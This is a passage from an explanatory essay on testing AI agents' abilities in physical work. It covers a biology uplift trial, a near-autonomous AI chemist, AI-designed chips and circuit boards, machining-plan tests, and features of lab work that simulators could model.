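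METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, which falls between the estimated costs of creating two well-known written biology tests ($0.4 million and $2.9 million). The written tests are cheaper to reuse, because running them on a new model takes little more than computing time. The trial needed four people for more than a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. METR proposes running a trial about every six months and using it to check the written tests that companies apply to each model in between.

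Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. The UK's AI Security Institute has reported results that are more encouraging for AI assistance, and therefore more worrying for biosecurity. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that AI makes non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recovering a virus. Its internal studies also found that novices with a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The first result is about writing plans, which Rodriguez and colleagues would also expect AI to help with. The second doesn't by itself show how much the AI contributed, since more than half of the internet-only group in the American trial managed to grow cells without AI.

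### An AI chemist with a robotic laboratory

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench, tested how well agents choose experiments, a skill they need if they are to direct a laboratory's work. It used 20 decisions from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. For each decision, an agent saw the records up to that point and had to commit to the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 40.5%. The agents usually interpreted past experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they had failed to use.

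Agents earn marks under these criteria for agreeing with what the laboratory decided, so an agent with a different but equally good idea would lose marks. Nobody ran the experiments that the agents proposed. A project by OpenAI and Molecule.one, a chemistry company, did run experiments proposed by AI. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes how GPT-5.4 worked with Maria, Molecule.one's own AI system, which controls an automated laboratory. The goal was to improve one of several reaction types that are important for making medicines.

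GPT-5.4 chose to work on a version of Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that joins a carbon atom to a nitrogen atom. This version is useful for making drugs but gives low yields, meaning that little of the starting material becomes the desired product. The model suggested adding a mild oxidant such as TEMPO, which surprised the chemists. People took part at most stages.

| Step | Who or what did it |
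|---|---|
| Writing the prompts that steered and graded ideas | People |
| Generating and ranking thousands of proposals | GPT-5.4 |
| Choosing four of the top-ranked proposals to test | People |
| Turning a proposal into detailed instructions | Maria, with corrections by people |
| Preparing supplies and chemicals | Partly people |
| Running 10,080 reactions and processing the data | Maria |
| Interpreting results and planning a second round | GPT-5.4 and Maria |
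| Repeating reactions by hand | People |

In the largest correction, chemists told the system to avoid a solvent that they worried might react with some of the stronger oxidants in the comparison. Using it could have spoiled part of the experiment without triggering an error message.

With the best conditions, the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions with a yield above 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. Maria's reactions use tiny volumes, which can produce effects that vanish at a normal scale, so chemists repeated 14 combinations of starting materials by hand. The yield rose in 11 of them and more than doubled in eight. If the additive made no difference, the chance of at least 11 of 14 improving would be only about 3%.

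This is good evidence that the idea works, though independent laboratories had not yet reproduced it when OpenAI published. GPT-5.4's share of the credit is harder to determine. *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, an account from inside the collaboration, says that the system operated "largely autonomously". OpenAI prefers "near-autonomous" because people made important decisions throughout. Chemists saw only the best-ranked ideas and chose four. Experiments supported three of those and disproved the fourth. That is an impressive rate for the whole selection process, but it is little evidence about the thousands of proposals that nobody tested. The project also had no comparison team of chemists working with the same robots for the same three months.

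The three months, from 4 March to 4 June 2026, covered everything from the first prompt to sharing the results with outside experts. A chemist doing three reactions a day, with no days off, would need more than nine years to run as many. OpenAI doesn't report what the work cost, so nobody can calculate a cost-to-target to compare with Lam's etching game.

This problem would have been hard to pose in a simulated laboratory. If the designers didn't know that TEMPO helps, their oracle would have returned no improvement, and a good idea would have been marked as a failure. The 10,080 measured results could now serve as an oracle for later agents, which would choose reactions and receive the recorded yields. That test would be cheap and realistic, but it could cover only reactions that Maria had already tested, and the discovery might be in newer models' training data.

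### Devices and chips that somebody built

For more than 40 years, engineers have been building hardware designed by AI programs. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, 1982) describes an attempt to invent three-dimensional devices for chips with several layers of transistors. The researchers used Eurisko, a program that searches for new ideas with rules of thumb and can also revise those rules.

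Lenat and colleagues had to decide how much physics to leave out. Eurisko first worked with electrons and holes moving through doped and undoped regions of exact size and shape. It soon produced the diode and two standard kinds of transistor. The researchers were not impressed, because these devices had short descriptions in the language they had given the program. The same doubt applies to an agent that rediscovers doping from a menu of suspected impurities. The researchers then considered describing only which parts connect, but most designs that were efficient in that description were impossible to build. They settled on equal-sized tiles, each representing a piece of metal or semiconductor.

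A rule that favoured symmetry then led Eurisko to a device with seven regions that computes two logic functions, NAND and OR, at once. James Gibbons made it in his laboratory in April 1982. The researchers had relied on him to work out how to manufacture promising designs, so a specialist supplied the physical detail that the tiles omitted. The result shows that a design from a simplified model could be manufactured. It doesn't show that the device was better than the alternatives, and the researchers' summary gives no speed or power figures.

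Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, scored candidate circuits without a model, by loading each one onto a real chip and measuring its output. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Thompson used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies and combines the best candidates, to configure 100 cells of the chip, an FPGA, to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock. This is difficult because each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while even the faster tone takes 100,000 nanoseconds to repeat. After 5,000 generations, over two to three weeks, the search produced a circuit that worked.

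Some of the circuit's cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value. These cells presumably affected their neighbours through the power supply or stray electrical coupling. The configuration also performed worse in another part of the same chip, and it was reliable only within the range of temperatures present during the search.

A standard digital simulator treats each cell as a logic gate with a fixed delay. It would have shown the unconnected cells doing nothing and probably rejected the circuit. A detailed analog simulation could include temperature and coupling, but it would also need that chip's imperfections, which nobody had measured. The search found a shortcut that exists only in hardware because it scored circuits on one chip in one room. Thompson and Paul Layzell later scored candidates on several chips at different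 temperatures to get circuits that worked more widely. A physical test therefore needs fresh versions as much as a simulated one does.

Newer programs have designed whole processors. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023), by a team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes a program that worked out the logic of a 32-bit processor in under five hours from examples of inputs and correct outputs. The manufactured chip ran the Linux operating system and performed about as well as Intel's 486SX, a processor from 1991. The program was not a language model, and people had to supply the examples. Also in 2023, researchers at New York University had GPT-4 write the description of a much simpler 8-bit processor while an engineer guided the conversation. They sent the design to be manufactured through Tiny Tapeout.

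These are single successes, and a team whose chip fails is less likely to write a paper about it. To estimate how often agents' designs work, researchers would have to build all of them, including those that look doubtful. Shared manufacturing runs now make this affordable for small circuits, but nobody appears to have tried it.

### Circuit boards from 2026 models

The evidence about printed circuit boards (PCBs) is thinner. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it showed the model placing components and drawing copper connections in KiCad, a free program for designing boards. The run took 2 minutes and 54 seconds, and OpenAI called the result manufacturable. Quilter's *Can LLMs Design PCBs?* (2026) argues that the demonstration doesn't show whether the finished board would work. A board can connect every pin and pass the design-rule check but still have signals that interfere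 with one another.

Quilter sells a rival layout system, so it has a reason to be critical, but its objection is correct, because a factory will make any board that follows its rules. GPT-6 Astra's score of 69.3% on EEBench, a test of circuit design, doesn't show that it can lay out a board well either, because EEBench simulates circuits and does not test their layout.

Quilter's own example is an eight-layer computer motherboard. Its system placed and routed the board, engineers made final corrections, and the company says the first manufactured version worked without a redesign. Anyone can download the design files, which makes this better evidence than a video. But Quilter's system is not a language model, so the motherboard isn't evidence about GPT-6 Astra. Quilter's only example for language models is a comment on the electronics site Hackaday, whose writer had used AI to design three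 simple boards that all worked the first time. We don't know how many other people tried and failed, so the comment shows only that designing simple boards this way is possible.

### Plans for machining metal parts

A machinist can often tell that a plan will fail before cutting anything. Karvonen (2025), in *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*, used this to test models. Each model saw a drawing of a small brass part and had to explain how to make it on a lathe and a milling machine. Karvonen, who has made prototype rocket engine parts, considers this kind of part routine. Karvonen judged the plans by reading them, without machining any parts.

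Most models failed at the first step. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic missed obvious holes and flat surfaces or described ones that didn't exist. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the main features in about one attempt in four, but its plans still had serious mistakes. It often placed the clamp over the spot it planned to drill, then proposed turning the clamp, which would still have covered that spot.

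Gemini also overlooked how easily the part would bend. The part is more than ten times as long as it is wide, and machinists start to worry at about three times. When Karvonen asked about vibration, Gemini suggested supporting the far end, a textbook remedy that could make such a thin brass part bow. Karvonen would start with a bar four times as thick as the finished part and cut to the final width in one deep pass, so the uncut metal keeps the part stiff. Textbooks usually recommend several light cuts, but Karvonen says machinists learn this exception from a mentor.

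Nobody appears to have repeated the test on this part with the models of late 2026. In *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts* (Andy), a mechanical engineer reports a similar test of newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on two different parts. A program checked each plan against 30 to 50 requirements, such as the order of the cuts and the depth of each one. The models sometimes produced a workable plan for the simpler part but never for the harder one. They were good at choosing the right bar of metal and at aiming for the middle of the permitted range of sizes. They were worse at leaving room for later steps, and asking them to review their own plans didn't help.

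High marks on such a checklist can be misleading, because one mistake may ruin the part. If a model met each of 40 requirements 97% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would produce a faultless plan only 0.97⁴⁰ = 30% of the time. The share could be higher because real mistakes cluster. Forgetting to support the part, for example, makes several later checks fail together. Andy points out that a few mistakes do no lasting harm, such as choosing a clamp that takes longer to set up. A useful score would separate mistakes that waste five minutes from those that ruin the part, and cutting the metal would show whether that separation was correct.

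The two tests probably make the job look easier than it is, because both cover only the plan. A machinist also has to listen for vibration, notice a worn tool and measure the part between cuts. But an agent connected to a real machine could also measure the part and correct a bad initial plan.

### What physical work adds, and what a simulator could include

*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. Six features of physical work help explain why, and a simulator can include some of them fairly easily.

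| Feature | What a simulator could include | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Results that arrive only after simulated days or weeks | Little, if the waiting times are realistic |
| Irreversible mistakes | Spoiled samples, broken tools and runs that end early | Kinds of damage that nobody programmed |
| Drift | Machines and instruments that slowly change | How a particular machine changes, unless somebody has recorded it |
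| Contamination | Residue that carries over from one step to the next | Sources that nobody suspects |
| Manual skill | A chance that a person or robot carries out a step badly | Touch, and improvement with practice |
| Unrecorded know-how | Rules that experts can state when asked | Habits that experts don't know they have |

Delay and irreversible mistakes are the easiest features to add, yet most of the tests in invented worlds return each result immediately and let the agent carry on after an error. With a delay, an agent has to start the next experiment before it knows how the last one turned out, as the novices did when they worked on several tasks in parallel. Permanent penalties would give the agent a reason to learn to be careful, which it doesn't have if it can always start again. Karvonen caused thousands of dollars of damage while learning to machine metal, and says that a single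 mistake can cost hundreds of thousands.

Software for planning cuts can already simulate most operations on a computer-controlled milling machine, so a test designer could end an attempt when the virtual tool hits a virtual clamp. Gemini's impossible clamping would fail such a test. Karvonen notes that many other manufacturing processes have no good simulator.

Drift and contamination are easy to add to a simulator but hard to make realistic. A designer can make a simulated etching machine's readings rise by 1% a day, and a good agent would then repeat an old recipe from time to time to check for drift. But the designer needs records of real machines to get the size and pattern of the drift right. Contamination is harder because its source may be unknown. Someone writing a simulator in 1939 would have had no reason to include phosphorus, the contaminant that Bell Labs' metallurgists later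 detected by its smell.

Robot simulators already represent some manual skill, although they handle touch poorly. To model a person working on an agent's advice, a simulator could make correct steps fail some of the time. The agent would then have to work out whether the plan was wrong or the person slipped, a problem that never arises when the simulator executes every instruction perfectly.

Suppose an agent thinks its plan has a 50% chance of being right, a right plan works 40% of the time in a novice's hands, and a wrong plan never works. After k failed attempts,

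P(plan is right) = 0.5 × 0.6ᵏ / (0.5 × 0.6ᵏ + 0.5) = 0.6ᵏ / (0.6ᵏ + 1)

One failure lowers the chance that the plan is right from 50% to 37.5%, and three lower it to 18%. In a simulator where a right plan always works, a single failure would lower it to zero, so an agent used to such simulators may abandon a good plan too early. The agent should also ask for evidence of what the person did, such as a photograph. In the randomised trial, 40% of participants with access to AI never uploaded an image.

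Unrecorded know-how is the hardest to include, because somebody has to record it first. An agent can then use it too, as it did with the skill packs in OpenLayout. Machinists could also write down the trick with the thick bar. But an expert may not think to mention a habit until somebody else gets the job wrong, so a designer would learn more by letting agents' plans fail on a few cheap pieces of brass than by only interviewing the machinist.
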